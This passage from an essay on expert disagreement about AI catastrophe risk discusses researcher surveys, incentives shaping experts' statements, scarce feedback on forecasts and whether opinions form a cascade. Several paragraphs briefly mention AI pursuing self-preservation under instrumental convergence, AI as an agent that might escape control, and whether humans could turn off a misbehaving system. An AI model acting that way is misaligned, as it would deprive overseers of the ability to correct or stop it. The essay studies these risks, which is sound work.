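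Experts could learn more by comparing reasons, but many of them don't know the main arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 10% of the people he emailed replied. Many respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

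The study's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but its detailed results don't support this. In those results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, plus an unknown share of the 63%.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw future AI as a tool that humans could control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. People who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the first view. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

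Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, which may be true of some researchers. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field had participants read a short passage about AI, and it barely changed their views. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours studying the arguments and remained sceptical.

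### Careers and funding

Experts' jobs can affect what they say. Lichtenberg reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. This is direct evidence that at least one leading expert felt constrained, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Interests can also make honest statements less informative. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's warning a few weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw his statement as a blunder or as marketing. A listener who can't tell whether a warning reflects evidence or an interest in publicity should give it less weight, even if it is sincere.

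Research funding raises similar suspicions. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think funders linked to effective altruism may have influenced how the group framed its questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk.

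In the models of reputation, evaluators eventually learn the truth and can reward accuracy. With AI catastrophe, they may have to wait until 2100, and if a catastrophe happens, it may be too late to reward anyone for predicting it. In the meantime, employers and funders must judge experts by something else, perhaps by whether they agree with colleagues. A safety organisation might then reward experts for being alarmed and an AI company might reward them for being calm, so each group would move towards its own consensus. This is plausible in theory, but the surveys don't test it.

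A resignation is harder to dismiss than a statement, because people seldom give up a well-paid job for a view they hold weakly. But an employee who studies the risks and finds them smaller than expected stays, and observers can't distinguish that employee from one who stays for the money. The number of alarmed resignations can therefore keep growing even if most people who look at the evidence are reassured. A rational observer would allow for this, as agents do in Guarino and colleagues' model, where they see only how many people invested.

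### A moving target with little feedback

The risk from AI depends on what people believe about it, unlike the state in the earlier models. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity, but others doubted it. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Warnings that lead governments to prevent a catastrophe may look mistaken afterwards.

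It therefore matters whether people are asked what will happen or what would happen without intervention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey on the second question, taken at a Harvard book talk. The audience's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% during the event. The respondents weren't mainly experts, and the shift was smaller among those who already knew the subject. The survey results aren't comparable with a forecast that allows for new laws and safeguards.

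Evidence about AI also goes out of date as new systems appear, so old opinions should lose weight, as they do in the model where a seed's quality changes. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to track whether experts revise their opinions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists again answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which they had first answered in summer 2025.

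Feedback is scarce because nobody will know for decades which long-range forecasts are right. This doesn't rule out learning, since farmers in the basic model can learn without ever seeing a harvest, but it makes it harder for people to discover that they have misjudged their own accuracy or someone else's. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The superforecasters' short-range record therefore gives only limited support to their low estimates for 2100.

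Smaller disasters may provide some feedback, but probably not much. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Because typical members of both groups already think such an event is more likely than not, seeing one would raise their probability of a later catastrophe by less than a factor of two. The details of the event could be more informative, for example if they showed whether anyone had been able to stop the system involved.

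### Whether opinions about AI risk are a cascade

Lichtenberg applies cascade theory to AI risk. Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests an information cascade may explain part of the difference, along with an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that Coxon is right. Lichtenberg also points to growing public hostility to data centres, which gave Coxon's warning a more receptive audience than earlier warnings had.

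The theory fits experts less well. A single cascade would produce agreement, but experts remain deeply divided. Each side could be in its own cascade, like Lobel and Sadler's eager and cautious farmers when they watch only their own kind. But the two sides in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks examining each other's arguments and hardly changed their views, and a cascade should have been easier to break. Different priors and standards of evidence better explain such persistent disagreement.

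Most AI researchers also may not be following a crowd on this question. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* observes that ideas about artificial general intelligence have spread strangely slowly through machine learning, and that confidence in a good outcome seems to explain little of researchers' inaction. Field's finding that many researchers barely know the arguments is consistent with this. Agents in a cascade ignore their private evidence and follow the majority, but people who haven't considered a question are not doing this.
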